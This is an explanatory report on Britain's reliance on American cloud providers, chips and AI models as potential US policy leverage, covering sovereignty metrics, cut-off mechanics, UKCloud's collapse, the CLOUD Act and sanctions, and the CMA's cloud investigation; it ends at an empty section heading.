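# British dependence on American computing power, chips and cloud companies as a source of policy leverage

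## What the dependence consists of and how it can become leverage

Britain's government, businesses and researchers depend on American companies for much of the technology that artificial intelligence runs on. They rent computers from Amazon Web Services, Microsoft and Google. Nvidia designs most of the specialised chips used for AI, and American developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic build many of the models that British users reach over the internet. This dependence looked like ordinary trade for years, but it became a political matter in the 2020s, when the United States began to restrict which foreigners could have its advanced chips and later its models. Meanwhile, British ministers were deciding how strictly to regulate frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI systems.

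The political worry is leverage, the ability to change another party's decision by threatening to withhold something it needs. America's leverage over Britain depends on what British users get from American suppliers and how easily someone could take it away. The amount of leverage differs from one layer of the technology to the next.

### Chips, buildings, clouds and models

Developers train and run AI models on accelerators, chips specialised for AI calculations. Most are graphics processing units (GPUs) designed by Nvidia. *Compute North vs. Compute South* (Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins, 2024) describes a narrow supply chain in which Nvidia leads in design, the Taiwanese company TSMC dominates manufacture, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the lithography machines that the most advanced chips require. Buyers can generally keep using chips they already have, so a halt in sales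 mainly affects the data centres they have yet to build.

Britain has many data centres, the buildings that house accelerators. Maria Savona's *Mapping the UK's data centres build-out* (Centre for Inclusive Trade Policy, 2026) counts 348 live sites at the end of 2025, with about 2.0 gigawatts of electrical capacity and 117 operators. The ten largest groups account for roughly three-fifths of that capacity. Only sixteen sites are "hyperscale", the type a giant cloud company builds for itself. About 65 per cent are colocation sites, where a landlord provides space, power and network connections and other firms bring the computers. The owner of a colocation site may therefore have no say over what the computers inside it do.

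The company that runs a cloud service controls who can use it. Many customers share its machines, renting processing power ("compute") by the hour instead of buying hardware. *Weaponised interdependence in a bipolar world* (Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins, 2025) puts the combined share of Amazon, Microsoft and Google in the global market for on-demand cloud infrastructure at roughly 70 per cent. These companies, often called hyperscalers, run their machines through a control plane, the software that grants, manages and withdraws customers' access.

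Models form the top layer. A British firm that uses a closed model such as Anthropic's Claude sends text to a server and receives an answer, while the model stays on machines that the developer or its cloud partner controls. Access can therefore end within hours, as it did when an American export order led Anthropic to switch off its newest models in June 2026. Users of an open-weight model instead download its trained parameters and run it on their own hardware, where the developer cannot recall it.

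### Whose territory, whose company, whose chips

Governments often speak of "compute sovereignty" without defining it. *AI Compute Sovereignty* (Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu, 2025) breaks the idea into three tests: how much AI compute is on a country's territory, the nationality of the companies that own the data centres, and the nationality of the companies that supply the accelerators. A country can do well on one test and badly on the others.

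To apply the tests, they took a census of nine public cloud providers covering about 70 per cent of the world market: the three American hyperscalers; Alibaba, Huawei and Tencent from China; and the smaller European firms Exoscale, Hetzner and OVHcloud. They counted cloud regions, which are clusters of linked data centres that a provider offers to customers as one location. Using a method the same three researchers had developed for *Compute North vs. Compute South*, they went through each provider's website and customer interface, listed its regions, and noted which accelerators a customer could rent in each. ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty*, a trade-press account of the results, gives the totals as 225 regions, of which 132 had accelerators, in 33 countries. Nine of those countries had only hardware suited to running models, not training them.

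Britain's published score comes from the earlier census, which covered six American and Chinese providers in October 2023. Lehdonvirta and colleagues found six cloud regions in Britain, two of them with GPUs. Both offered Nvidia's A100, a chip from 2020, and neither offered the H100, then the newest. The United States had 22 regions with GPUs, eight of them with H100s. So Britain passed the territorial test, but with older equipment than American customers could rent at home.

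Britain was almost bound to fail the ownership test because none of the nine providers in the later census is British, so every British region in it belongs to a foreign company. According to ITPro, only the United States, China and a handful of European countries pass, and the researchers caution that smaller local providers outside the census may add meaningful capacity. The chip test is also skewed, because the 2023 census looked only for Nvidia models and could not have found a British alternative. But the later census found that most accelerators everywhere were Nvidia's.

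A region count is also a poor measure of how many chips there are. A site with a few dozen A100s scores the same as a site with thousands. Cloud companies do not disclose how many chips they have at each location, so OECD's *AI compute*, which publishes an automated version of the census, includes the same warning.

Researchers from the Oxford Martin School told MPs in July 2026 that Britain hosts around 4 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity but has sovereign control over only about 0.1 per cent (*Oxford researchers warn Parliament that the UK cannot rely on access*, 2026). If both figures are right, Britain controls roughly one-fortieth of the AI compute on its soil. The school's announcement gives no method and does not say what the researchers counted as control. They could have counted only state-owned machines, or included those of privately owned British cloud firms. Excluding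 any machine with foreign chips would bring the figure close to zero. Remarks by Amro Awad, one of the researchers, suggest that the criterion was the operator's nationality. The 0.1 per cent figure is best read as an expert judgement that the share is very small.

Better-documented work supports the general pattern, though not for Britain specifically. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2026) compiled data on 775 existing and planned data-centre projects outside the United States. American companies operated 18 per cent of the projects but 48 per cent by value, and 56 per cent by value of the projects reported to involve AI. The paper used investment as a proxy for computing capacity. It identified no operator for projects worth 36 per cent of the total value, so the American share could well be higher.

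Hosting still has value, because a state can inspect and tax data centres on its territory and, at least in principle, require checks on what developers run there. Lehdonvirta and colleagues point out that a state without data centres has a harder time enforcing its AI rules, since other states may contest its jurisdiction. But a second government can also have authority over the same machines.

### How a server in Britain stops working

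Suppose a British public agency rents accelerators in a London data centre from an American cloud company. An agency employee signs in remotely, and the company's identity service checks the credentials. The company's control plane then picks a free machine, loads the agency's software, connects storage and starts billing. Every later change, such as adding capacity or replacing a failed server, also goes through the cloud company's software.

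Now suppose Washington orders the company to stop serving that agency. International law lets a state claim jurisdiction over its own nationals, including companies, even for what they do abroad. Richardson and colleagues call the operator a "jurisdictional hook" because the American government can use it to affect what happens in a building over which it has no territorial claim. The parent company tells its engineers, who need not be in Britain, to suspend the account. The identity service then rejects the agency's credentials, and the control plane refuses its requests. The engineers can also shut down whatever the agency is running. If the company's own key service holds the keys that encrypt the agency's files, the agency also loses access to those files, even if they are stored on disks a few miles away.

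The chips still work and the building still has power, but neither the agency nor the landlord has the administrator access or the software needed to use them. Awad described the same outcome to Parliament. The Oxford Martin School quotes him as saying that if the companies or their governments restricted access, "the physical servers in UK data centres could become unusable."

Cloud engineers commonly design running machines to survive a fault in the control plane, so losing the control plane alone might leave many programs working for a time, but without repairs or new capacity. A deliberate suspension would disrupt more than that. A court could order the company's British subsidiary to restore service, but the subsidiary may be unable to comply if its parent holds the credentials. The government could also seize the site, but engineers would then have to wipe the machines and rebuild the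 software from scratch.

British financial regulation already has to deal with this corporate structure. In July 2026 the Treasury made its first designations under a regime for overseeing outside suppliers critical to the financial system. *The Digital Sovereignty Brief #5*, a newsletter on British digital policy, reported that the designations covered four cloud providers through their Luxembourg, Irish and British subsidiaries, but not the American parent companies (informationmatters, 2026).

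*AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* (Cruzes, 2026) distinguishes legal sovereignty, meaning jurisdiction and formal ownership, from operational sovereignty, the ability to see what a system is doing and act on it. American suppliers now promise customers more operational sovereignty from products sold as "sovereign". Stanford HAI's *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings* says such products increase domestic control over infrastructure and data, but concludes that they often change the form of dependence. A buyer would still want to know who can push a software update and what happens if the updates stop.

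The nearest evidence of how bad a cut-off would be comes from accidents. On 7 December 2021, a brief fault at one Amazon data centre in Virginia froze mobile banking apps, warehouses and security cameras across the eastern United States. Lehdonvirta and colleagues use the episode to suggest what could happen if a country that relies on the cloud were denied cloud services, but they rate a complete and sustained loss of access as very unlikely.

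### When dependence gives leverage

The standard account of how vulnerability to a cut-off can expose a state to pressure is *Weaponized Interdependence*, by the political scientists Farrell and Newman (2019). They argue that global networks tend to concentrate around a few hubs, largely because each new user gains by joining the network that others already use. A state with authority over a hub can monitor what passes through it (the panopticon effect) or shut others out (the chokepoint effect). One of their cases is the American use of SWIFT, the messaging system that banks use for international payments, to reimpose a financial blockade on Iran.

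Britain once had this kind of leverage itself. When consortia of national telecoms companies laid the early fibre-optic cables under the Atlantic, the lines converged on a few landing points, including Porthcurno in Cornwall, and control of that site gave the British government power over the traffic. Drawing on earlier research into those cables, Lehdonvirta and colleagues argue that the hub is now the company that owns the network. The hyperscalers' networks are spread around the world but their ownership is concentrated, so the advantage goes to the company's home state.

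A threat works only if the target has few good substitutes, and their availability differs between layers. *Weaponised interdependence in a bipolar world* holds that countries have more freedom when there are two sets of hubs, American and Chinese, than when there is one. Britain can make less use of that freedom because it is a close American ally, and in 2020 it ordered Huawei's equipment out of its 5G networks. A British customer that switches from one American cloud company to another still relies on a company subject to American law, and *Digital Sovereignty as a Quality Attribute for Software Architectures* (2026) cites observers who say that European customers rarely manage even that kind of switch.

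Substitutes for the models are easier to find. *Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) reports a joint test by Britain's AI Security Institute, the government body that examines advanced models, and its American counterpart. The test compared Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, with leading American models on a simulated attack on a company network. Kimi K3 completed 17 of the 32 steps on average, and the American models completed 28.5. The American models were clearly better at this one kind of task, but a country relying on Kimi K3 would still have a capable model. It would also still need accelerators to run the model, so its dependence would shift from models to chips.

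The government applying pressure must also be able to withhold the supply. With chips, it can stop future deliveries. Control over cloud operators goes further, as Richardson and colleagues observe, because it reaches compute already installed abroad. In either case the government needs legal authority and the company's cooperation, and the company may want something different. Duffy's *America's Digital Empire Has a Trust Problem* describes the hyperscalers' position as a product of commercial logic and the companies as answerable to shareholders. A company can also make threats without an order from Washington, for instance to withhold a product or an investment from a country whose rules it dislikes.

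The remaining conditions, credibility and cost, come from general bargaining theory and tend to conflict. Cutting Britain off from American clouds altogether would do enormous damage there, but it would also deprive American companies of a large market, disrupt American firms' own operations in London and alarm every other foreign customer. "Coercion invites exit, and repeated coercion accelerates it," Woodward and Rogoyski write. Their precedent is Galileo, the satellite navigation system that America's European allies paid for partly because Washington might deny them the GPS signal. The Tony Blair Institute's *Technological Chokepoints* advises a government that controls a chokepoint to preserve its leverage within coalitions of allies, and to treat it as a deterrent against those exposed to it rather than a routine weapon.

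Small threats are therefore the most likely to be believed. A slow export licence, a postponed investment or delayed access to a new model does little harm to the side imposing it and is easy to reverse. Reversibility matters because a target has no reason to give way unless it expects the pressure to stop if it does.

### Held, used and anticipated

America can have leverage over Britain without using it. Ownership figures and the workings of the control plane are evidence only that the leverage exists. To show that it has been used, one needs evidence that an American official or company demanded a particular British decision and made a threat or withheld access to get it. A cut-off with no demand attached is not bargaining, though it may harm Britain and reveal how exposed it is.

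Leverage can also work without a threat. A minister who expects a hostile reaction from Washington, or from a company planning a data centre, may drop a proposal before anyone objects. Richardson and colleagues similarly suggest that alignment with American rules may result more from reliance on American operators than from choice. *Programmable Sovereignty*, a paper from the Portulans Institute, gives a reason for such caution, arguing that rules can be disregarded when they matter most if there is no fallback computing capacity to support them. The Bennett School (2025), a public policy school at Cambridge, likewise warns that Britain may lack the power to audit algorithms and set standards without sovereignty over the underlying infrastructure.

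These arguments are about the expected effects of dependence, and restraint of this sort is hard to prove. A minister who shelves a bill for fear of American retaliation leaves much the same public record as one who thinks the bill would be bad for British business. Telling them apart requires internal papers, testimony from people involved in the decision, or a policy change soon after a change in American pressure.

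## How Britain came to run on American clouds

The British government turned to cloud computing partly to escape its dependence on a few big suppliers. On 5 May 2013 Francis Maude, the Cabinet Office minister, announced a "cloud first" policy, under which public bodies buying IT should fully evaluate cloud services before considering anything else. He made this compulsory for central government and strongly recommended it to the wider public sector, though a department could choose something else if it could show better value for money. The announcement, *Government adopts 'Cloud First' policy for public sector IT*, presented G-Cloud, the government's new catalogue of cloud services, as a way out of long contracts and "dependence on an oligopoly of large suppliers". The catalogue listed 708 companies, more than 80 per cent of them small or medium-sized. A year later Maude added that no government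 IT contract should exceed £100m and no hosting contract should last more than two years.

### The rise and liquidation of UKCloud

UKCloud was the kind of company Maude hoped to encourage. Its co-founder Jeff Thomas recalls in Computer Weekly's *Ex-UKCloud chairman airs economic fears over growing dominance of US hyperscalers* that Maude asked him in 2011 whether the government could rent data centres for two years at a time instead of ten. Thomas, who ran a data-centre business, replied that nobody could move in and out of a building that often, but that data could move every hour. He proposed to install the machines himself, run them as a cloud to the government's security standards, and charge by the hour. The company's quarterly sales through G-Cloud peaked at £8.1m in early 2016/17. That year it made a £4.4m profit and was the public sector's third-biggest cloud supplier.

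Amazon Web Services (AWS) and Microsoft both opened British data-centre regions in late 2016. Until then, neither could offer storage on British soil, as domestic suppliers could. Government policy then moved in the Americans' favour. In January 2017 the Government Digital Service, which sets IT standards for Whitehall, declared public cloud safe for most government information. A month later the Cabinet Office told central departments to prefer public cloud, whose machines are open to any paying customer, over private clouds and "community" clouds reserved for a particular group. British providers feared that buyers would take "public cloud" to mean the American giants. Under the current *Government Cloud First policy*, departments should still prefer public cloud, but they should also use a range of vendors and manage the risk of lock-in.

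UKCloud lost £2.5m in 2018/19 and £17.9m in the year to March 2020. Its accounts, filed late in September 2021, showed that it needed £30m to keep trading. The Cabinet Office advised the company's public-sector customers to look for other hosts, and many left. According to Computer Weekly, an investor had been close to a deal valuing UKCloud at more than £200m. Thomas's investment company bought UKCloud in January 2022, but UKCloud went into liquidation that October.

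Thomas argues that the Cabinet Office made UKCloud's collapse inevitable, but he is hardly neutral, and the company's losses had grown sevenfold before officials intervened. In its 2018 accounts, UKCloud blamed its earlier downturn on competition from companies such as AWS and Microsoft. The Cabinet Office's warning probably hastened the collapse, since it drove away customers just when the company needed to reassure investors. But officials had a reason to give the warning, because public services were running on machines whose owner might go bust.

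Other domestic suppliers declined at about the same time. Datacentred, a Salford company, filed for administration in September 2017 after learning that HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), its biggest customer, planned to move to AWS. Quarterly G-Cloud income at Eduserv, a not-for-profit provider in Bristol, rose to £2.5m in early 2017 and fell to nothing by late 2019. In July 2021 seven British providers told a Cabinet Office minister in a letter that the market had become "difficult and untenable". Several of them now resell the hyperscalers' services.

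Bulk discounts reinforced the shift. The Crown Commercial Service, then the government's central buying agency, negotiated lower AWS prices for public bodies that commit to spending a certain amount. It made similar deals with Microsoft, Google and Oracle, but none with a British cloud provider. Nicky Stewart of the Open Cloud Coalition, an industry group, also blames direct awards, in which a buyer picks a supplier from the catalogue without a competition. She told Computer Weekly for its article *Breaking the stranglehold* that some were worth hundreds of millions of pounds, although official guidance reserved them for small or urgent purchases.

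The Home Office's contracts with AWS show how far government buying had moved from Maude's limits. The department signed a £120m contract in 2019 and renewed it for £450m in 2023. A procurement notice now suggests that the next one could exceed £1bn (Kelly, 2026, *AWS cloud contract could cost Home Office over £1 billion*). The Cabinet Office has defended its record by pointing out that small and medium-sized firms received about 40 per cent of spending on one version of G-Cloud, but that figure does not show whose computing capacity those firms were selling.

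### What the public sector spends

In the financial year 2023/24, 95 per cent of central and local public bodies spent money on hyperscale cloud services. The share rises to 99 per cent when software that runs on those clouds is included. Both figures come from Computer Weekly's *This rise of the splinternet?*, which covers more than 1,100 departments, councils, police forces and NHS organisations.

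The data came from Tussell, a company that tracks public procurement and publishes an annual list of the 150 technology suppliers that receive the most public money. In 2023/24 those suppliers received about £17.7bn for technology of every kind, or 84 per cent of total spending. Computer Weekly identified which of them were hyperscalers or accredited resellers of hyperscale cloud, and found that £9.9bn had gone to those companies.

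The biggest spenders on this measure were:

| Public body | Payments to hyperscalers and their resellers, 2023/24 |
|---|---|
| Ministry of Defence | £1.09bn |
| HM Revenue & Customs | £1.01bn |
| Home Office | £775m |
| Department for Work and Pensions | £622m |
| NHS England | £442m |

The £9.9bn is the public money paid to companies that sell cloud computing, and it covers more than cloud services. AWS is the only hyperscaler that appears in the data under its own name. Most of the rest of the cloud spending passes through some thirty resellers, such as Softcat and Capgemini, which often sell consultancy as well. Computer Weekly also counted Oracle and IBM as hyperscalers. The government puts its own spending on computing power and data storage at about £1bn a year, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt to consolidate GBP 1 bln annual cloud spending*. The table shows the Ministry of Defence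 alone spending more than that, so the two totals measure different things. The government's figure is probably closer to the cost of renting the machines.

Spending is only a rough guide to dependence, because a cheap service can be hard to do without. Computer Weekly's *Mapping the UK public sector's hyperscale dependence* used public internet records to trace which companies handle email, logins and web traffic for 19 departments and 10 councils. All but one of the 29 relied on at least one supplier subject to American law. Microsoft, Google and Amazon accounted for 867 of the 2,823 connections it found, or about three in ten, while two-thirds led to infrastructure it classed as internal or local. But the American connections included the mail gateways and identity checks that staff and the public use to reach the other systems, so a department could lose access to machines it owns if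 those failed.

### American demands for British data

Under the Clarifying Lawful Overseas Use of Data (CLOUD) Act of 2018, American law-enforcement agencies can demand data that companies under American jurisdiction control, wherever it is stored. Investigators normally need a warrant from a judge to obtain the contents of emails or files. An American prosecutor could, for example, seek files that a British council keeps in an Amazon data centre in London. Amazon would receive the demand, and the council might never hear of it. If the council had encrypted the files and kept the only keys, Amazon could hand over only unreadable data.

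Britain and the United States signed a data access agreement under the Act in 2019, and it took effect in October 2022. It lets each country's authorities send orders in serious criminal cases directly to companies in the other, which is faster than asking the other government for help. American authorities may not use these orders to target people in Britain, but they can still use an ordinary American warrant. A company can ask the judge to cancel or narrow such a warrant if the customer is neither American nor resident in the United States and compliance might break British law. The Act gives companies this right only when the other country has such an agreement. The judge weighs the competing interests and may still order disclosure.

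Intelligence agencies have separate powers under section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which covers foreigners outside the United States.

Actual disclosures appear to be rare. Computer Weekly's *Go big or go home* reports AWS's statement that since 2020 no request has led it to disclose to the American government any business or government content stored outside the United States. But a company cannot promise that this will continue. Microsoft France's legal director, Anton Carniaux, told the French Senate under oath that he could not guarantee that French citizens' data would never go to American authorities without French consent, according to a July 2026 House of Lords Library briefing. In March 2026 the British technology minister Ian Murray told Parliament that his department had made no central assessment of what the CLOUD Act means for government data, though officials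 had considered the Act when they approved certain transfers of personal data to the United States.

### Sanctions and the prosecutor's email

Sanctions law gives Washington the power to stop a service, whereas the CLOUD Act can only expose British information. Under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977, a president can declare a national emergency and forbid American companies from dealing with listed people or organisations. The Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control administers the sanctions. Killock (2026), in *Tech Giants and Giant Slayers*, a report for the digital-rights campaign Open Rights Group, counts eleven uses of the law against 2,800 people during Donald Trump's first presidency. He notes that the 1977 Act's protections for speech should, in theory, stop a president from using it to bar someone from email.

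A dispute in 2025 put that protection in doubt. In February Trump imposed sanctions on the International Criminal Court, which had issued an arrest warrant for Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu. The court's chief prosecutor, Karim Khan, then lost access to his Microsoft email account. Many Europeans took this as proof that Washington could use an American company to disable a foreign institution.

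Microsoft disputes that reading. A spokesperson said the company and the court had stayed in contact during the events that led to the "disconnection of its sanctioned official", Khan, but that Microsoft had never stopped or suspended its services to the court itself. The statement leaves unclear who decided to disconnect Khan's account and who carried out the decision. Killock writes that the sanctions led Microsoft to shut down the court's email facilities, which goes further than this evidence supports.

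Either way, a senior foreign official lost an everyday service because of American sanctions. The sanctions have since reached eleven of the court's officials, including eight judges. One of them, the Canadian judge Kimberly Prost, reportedly lost Google and Amazon accounts. The court replaced Microsoft's services with openDesk, a European open-source alternative, in October 2025, according to Think Digital Partners' *Open Rights Group urges UK to curb US tech reliance* (2026).

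The sanctions were a reprisal for the court's investigations, so they were coercive, but Britain was not the target. For Britain, the case is evidence that this power exists and that American companies will comply when it is used, at least against named individuals.

### The warning and the case for staying

Killock argues that if London and Washington fell out, for instance over Greenland, the United States could exploit Britain's dependence through surveillance, price rises, "service withdrawals or suspensions, or the threat of any of these". He also objects that the government has kept its thinking secret. The public version of the 2025 National Risk Register lists the dominance of global technology companies as a "chronic" risk but omits shutdowns and sanctions, and the full analysis of chronic risks is classified. Killock's main remedy is open-source software, which the state could inspect,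 alter and move between suppliers.

Public bodies had practical reasons for choosing American cloud companies. HMRC's then chief executive, Jon Thompson, told MPs in 2017 that leaving Datacentred for AWS had halved the department's cloud costs and made its services more resilient. His evidence appears in CCStartup's *How the US tech giants opening UK datacentres shook up* (2021), a reprint of a Computer Weekly article. In *Government's Cloud First Policy is 12!* (2025), officials at the Government Digital Service credit the Cloud First policy with better services, savings and improved security. Size helps providers deliver these benefits, because a company with data centres around the world can absorb a sudden surge in demand and spread the cost of security engineers over millions of customers. Even Stewart, who campaigns for British providers, accepts that some work suits a hyperscaler.

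UKCloud's failure also complicates the argument for buying British. Its customers had to find new hosts because their supplier ran out of money, a more ordinary danger than American sanctions. But the savings came when departments still had several suppliers to choose from, so HMRC's halved bill in 2017 does not show what a department with few alternatives will pay in future.

### What a sudden cut-off would take

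Cutting off the British state would take far more than the measures against Khan. A president using the 1977 Act would have to declare an emergency and list the British government or many of its agencies. Export controls might be another route. The companies would then have to identify the affected accounts, including those bought through British resellers, and suspend them through the control plane. They might also resist, since Microsoft promised in April 2025 to "vigorously contest" any government request to stop supplying cloud services to European customers. A lawsuit could delay the cutoff, but an American company that lost would have to obey or face penalties.

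Britain would have nowhere to move its systems at short notice. The public sector took 13 years to put 60 per cent of its digital services in the cloud, according to the government's *Cloud Challenge Book 2026* (DSIT, 2026). Owen Sayers, a security consultant who has worked on national policing systems, told Computer Weekly that the links between public services and American suppliers had become "quite impossible to unpick" quickly, and that nobody was volunteering to try.

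British officials have published no estimate of how likely a deliberate cut-off is. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, has described the problem as narrow supply chains and single points of failure, and "less as an issue of dependence on any single country". Dave Michels, a cloud law researcher at Queen Mary University of London, considers a cut-off between allies very unlikely but says it would be extremely disruptive. Matthias Bauer of the European Centre for International Political Economy is "highly sceptical" that Trump would impose one. *Rewiring the state* (2026), a report by MPs on the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, calls the government "worryingly comfortable" with its reliance on a few large suppliers.

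The government has nevertheless begun to seek some of the protection it would need against a cut-off. The *Cloud Challenge Book*, which invites proposals from industry, seeks cloud services that keep working "with minimal degradation when global connectivity is limited". DSIT, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, cites the economic damage caused by disruption to services that rely on a single region or a constant connection. A system that can run without its supplier's global network would also be harder to switch off from abroad. In December 2026 ministers launched a National Cloud Infrastructure Programme to pool about £1bn of purchases and improve opportunities for British firms (Woollacott, 2026, *Government launches new cloud buying program*).

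The Ministry of Defence has already agreed a £400m contract with Google for a more isolated cloud, with controls based in Britain and no reliance on the public internet, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. That should make an instant shutdown much harder. Killock objects that the vendor still controls the software in such products, so foreign law could end access in the long run even if the machines keep running at first.

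## The competition investigation into Amazon and Microsoft, 2022 to 2026

A British customer that cannot easily leave its cloud supplier is already exposed to high prices and poor terms, even if a deliberate cut-off is unlikely. Ofcom, the communications regulator, began studying this problem on 6 October 2022. A year later it passed the matter to the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), Britain's competition regulator. The CMA has legal powers over Amazon's and Microsoft's business in Britain, and in December 2026 it was still deciding how far to use them.

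Ofcom worried about the fees providers charge for moving data out, technical obstacles to switching or combining clouds, and discounts that reward customers for keeping their spending with one provider. Its *Cloud services market study final report*, published on 5 October 2023, explains that Ofcom acted because AWS and Microsoft might entrench their positions if customers could not move easily, and rivals might never grow large enough to challenge them.

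The CMA gave the case to an inquiry group of four members from its panel of outside experts, chaired by Kip Meek. Inquiry groups reach their findings independently of the CMA's board. According to the timetable in the CMA's *Cloud services market investigation*, the group published provisional findings on 28 January 2025 and its final decision on 31 July, four days before the legal deadline.

### How customers become locked in

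Cloud companies generally let customers bring data in for free but charge them to take it out. The CMA's *Egress fees working paper* (2024) explains how these "egress fees" deter customers from switching provider and from using two clouds together. A customer that switches pays once to move its files, while one that uses two clouds pays whenever data crosses between them.

Suppose a British company keeps 100 terabytes (100,000 gigabytes) in one cloud and pays an egress fee of 6p a gigabyte to move data out, roughly the big providers' list price at the time. Moving everything out would cost £6,000. If storage costs 2p a gigabyte each month, the company's monthly storage bill is £2,000, so leaving would cost as much as three months' storage. If the company stayed but sent 20 terabytes a month to a rival's cloud for analysis, it would pay an extra £1,200 a month, or £14,400 a year.

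A company that spends millions on processing power would hardly notice fees of this size. They affect smaller customers and those who use the cloud mainly for storage most, according to the CMA's *Summary of final decision* (2025). The bill also rises if a customer runs the old and new systems side by side during the move and has to copy data between them.

In this example, £6,000 would pay for only a few weeks of an engineer's time, and rebuilding the company's systems could take much longer. Each provider's databases, security settings and management tools have different features and interfaces, so a program written for Amazon's cloud may need substantial changes before it runs on Microsoft's, and staff must learn the new system. A program split between the two clouds may also run more slowly because messages have further to travel.

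Under a committed-spending discount, a customer promises to spend a certain amount with one provider over several years and pays lower prices in return, as British public bodies do under the government's bulk deals. This gives the customer a reason to put its next project on the same cloud. Ofcom had listed these discounts among its concerns, but the CMA found that rival providers could match them and still make a profit. It concluded that the agreements, in their current form, did not harm competition.

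The inquiry group's most pointed finding was about Microsoft's software licences. Many businesses depend on Microsoft products such as Windows Server and the SQL Server database, which they can run on Microsoft's cloud, Azure, or on a competitor's. If a business chooses AWS, Amazon must pay Microsoft for the right to supply the software. The CMA found that, for some products, the wholesale price Amazon and Google pay can be higher than the retail price Microsoft charges some of its own cloud customers. Amazon and Google pass on at least part of that cost to their customers. In most cases, a business that already owns licences cannot use them on AWS or Google's cloud.

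To decide whether this harmed competition, the group asked whether Microsoft could shut out its rivals, had an incentive to do so, and had actually weakened them through its licensing. It provisionally found that all three were true (Oxford Law Blogs, 2025). In its final decision, the group upheld the conclusion that Microsoft's licensing harms competition. Part of the evidence was that customers used certain Microsoft products far more on Azure than on the other two clouds. The group thought the gap was too large for licensing not to account for some of it.

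### What the inquiry group found and recommended

British customers spent £10.5bn on cloud services in 2024, and their spending had grown by nearly 30 per cent a year since 2020. The CMA divided the market into infrastructure services, such as raw processing and storage, and platform services, which are tools for building and running programs. Its market share estimates cover Britain and the European Economic Area together, and it publishes them as ranges to protect confidential figures.

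| Provider | Infrastructure services, 2024 | Platform services, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 30–40% | 20–30% |
| AWS | 30–40% | 10–20% |
| Google | 5–10% | 5–10% |

Fewer than 1 per cent of customers switch provider each year. This alone does not prove that switching is difficult, since satisfied customers also stay, and many told the CMA that they valued the quality and innovation of American clouds. But the CMA also found that Microsoft and AWS had for years earned returns well above their cost of capital, the return investors require. If customers could switch easily, competitors would normally have undercut the two companies.

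The CMA's figure of £500m a year illustrates what British customers would overpay if prices were 5 per cent higher than in a well-functioning market. In that case, customers who paid £10.5bn would otherwise have paid £10bn. The CMA chose the 5 per cent as an example and did not measure the actual overcharge, though press coverage often presents the £500m as its estimate of the cost.

Accelerators played a small part in the case. Microsoft, AWS and Google were strong in renting them out, helped by their partnerships with AI developers, and other cloud companies were much weaker. But few customers rented accelerators, and most of those were AI developers. The group concluded that AI had not yet materially changed competition in the wider cloud market, but expected it to matter more as ordinary customers began choosing a cloud provider for its AI models.

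The inquiry group recommended that the CMA's board give priority to investigating Microsoft and AWS for strategic market status (SMS) in cloud services. The Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 created this designation, which lets the CMA impose binding conduct rules on a powerful digital company and adjust them as the market changes. The group could have ordered remedies itself, but it thought detailed rules for cloud services would be hard to get right in a single attempt. It called SMS investigations of the two companies "the only effective remedy" that could deal with all the harm it had found.

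Both companies objected to the decision, as ITPro's *‘Misses the mark’* reported. The Balanced Economy Project, which campaigns against concentrated corporate power, made the opposite complaint in *Cloud giants are found to be harming UK competition*. The board would not choose its next investigations until early 2026, and the campaigners expected any meaningful intervention to take another 12 to 18 months.

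### The board takes voluntary commitments

The board met on 25 March 2026 and announced its decision six days later. It did not open an SMS investigation into either company's cloud business. The law firm Macfarlanes called this "a surprise move" in its analysis, *CMA decision to shelve cloud services SMS investigations raises questions*. The board instead accepted voluntary commitments on data transfers and compatibility, and promised to review progress in six months. It also decided to investigate Microsoft for SMS in business software, but opened no SMS investigation into Amazon.

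The CMA's *Actions on cloud and business software* (2026) describes the commitments. Customers leaving either cloud now have 180 days to take their data out free of charge, up from 60 days at Microsoft and 90 at AWS, and they qualify even if they move only one service. The company in the example above would save the full £6,000. If it used two clouds together, its provider could charge no more than its own cost for the transfers. Both companies also agreed to connect their data centres directly to each other's and to Google's, and to give competitors a formal way to request technical changes.

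Amazon and Microsoft agreed to write the terms on fees into British customers' contracts, so a customer could sue if either company broke them. The CMA cannot impose a penalty for a broken commitment, but it can respond by opening the SMS investigation it had chosen not to open.

Some of the improvements came from European Union law. Microsoft had already capped its charges for transfers between clouds in September 2025, in both Britain and the EU, to comply with the EU's Data Act. Both companies also committed to applying in Britain the technical standards they adopt under that law. Britain therefore gained from rules that are binding in a larger market, but it has no power to enforce them. The CMA acknowledges that it also cannot enforce the promises Microsoft made to the European Commission about its Teams software, which Microsoft has voluntarily extended to Britain.

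British cloud companies doubted the commitments would achieve much. Simon Hansford of Civo warned that such promises are "difficult to enforce" in The Stack's *AWS, Azure offer data egress sweeteners at the point of a sword*. Civo's chief executive, Mark Boost, told ITPro's *Microsoft, Amazon cloud practice changes spark mixed industry reaction* that voluntary arrangements outside the SMS system would have no real impact. Nicky Stewart of the Open Cloud Coalition was more patient, but wanted "swift action" if the companies fell short. Smaller providers had also complained to the CMA about public procurement, according to Tech Policy Press's *UK cloud regulator opts for voluntary commitments, launches Microsoft investigation*. Some said the largest companies had unfair access to politicians and senior civil servants.

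Microsoft argued that the market was already competitive, pointing out in *Working constructively with the UK CMA to support customer choice* (2026) that Google, one of the complainants, had grown faster than Amazon or Microsoft in the last quarter of 2025. But Google started from a much smaller share, so one quarter of fast growth is weak evidence that customers can leave the two leaders.

The CMA did not try to reduce Britain's reliance on American technology. In its paper, it mentioned growing concern in Parliament about "technology sovereignty" but left that policy to ministers. Easier switching could help a British provider with a good offer, but the commitments do not reduce Washington's authority over the three hyperscalers. A customer that moves from one to another still has a supplier subject to American law.

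### The six-month review and the Microsoft case

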